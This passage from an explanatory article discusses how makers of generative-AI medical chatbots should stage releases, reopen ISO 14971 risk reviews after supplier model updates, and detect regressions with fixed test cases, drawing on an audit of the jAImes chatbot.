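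The trade seems reasonable for mild, reversible harms, such as a poor choice of skin cream, because patients lose little while the maker learns. For chest pain or suicide, it should be allowed only with a staged release. Clinicians would read every conversation at first, and the service would grow only as the upper limit on its failure rate fell, so the fewest patients would be exposed when uncertainty was greatest. A full launch with a promise to monitor exposes the most patients at that point. FDA's pilot of sales without prior authorisation, which Limbic has joined, could provide the first evidence on how the trade works if the companies publish their failures as well as their benefits.

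### When a model update reopens the review

Under ISO 14971, the maker has to return to the risk file if it learns of a new hazard, if an estimated risk is no longer acceptable, if the benefits no longer outweigh the overall risk, or if the state of the art changes. A model update from the supplier can cause any of these, and the maker can't know which until it has tested the update. Every update should therefore reopen the review. Some parts of the review will take only minutes.

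| Change | What to repeat before patients use it |
| --- | --- |
| A correction to fixed emergency text | Check the wording and that the text still appears when it should |
| A new prompt, filter setting or set of documents | Test every control it could affect, and re-estimate those risks |
| A new version of the supplier's model | Test all controls, re-estimate all probabilities and the overall risk, and sign again |
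| A new ability, such as reading photographs | All of the above, plus the intended use and the hazard list |
| No announced change, but the usual tests give different answers | Treat it as a new version, and roll back or halt until someone explains it |

The last row covers a gap in US quality rules. Lenz points out that a design change triggers new verification, but a generative product's behaviour can drift without any distinct change. FDA is considering how much of this to supervise, and Arnold & Porter describe options ranging from records in the maker's own quality system to authorisation before each change. A predetermined change control plan falls between the two, with FDA approving a set of future changes and their tests in advance. Such a plan works well for changes the maker controls, but a supplier's update is harder to describe beforehand because the maker may not know what the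 supplier altered.

Audit results for one version don't carry over to the next. At the first maintenance after the study, the operators of jAImes replaced the model that wrote its answers and the one that indexed its documents, and strengthened the crisis protocol. When they re-ran the conversation in which the emergency response had failed, the response worked. Lange and colleagues note that this verifies only that repair. Their 4% figure applies to the old version, and the new one could be better or worse.

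Random audits are also slow to reveal that an update has made the model's answers worse. Suppose the old version fails critically in one conversation in 500 and the new one in one in 250. Reviewers would need to read about 12,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Running the same difficult cases through both versions is much faster. If the old version handled 1,000 dosing questions correctly and the new one gets ten wrong, the maker knows within an hour that something has changed and can examine the ten wrong answers.

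A maker can avoid some of this work by staying on an old version, but only for a while. Suppliers retire models, which is why Lange and colleagues can no longer reproduce individual jAImes answers. Newer models may also make fewer dangerous errors. Once safer alternatives are available, the state of the art has changed, and the maker has to review its old version even though that version is unchanged.
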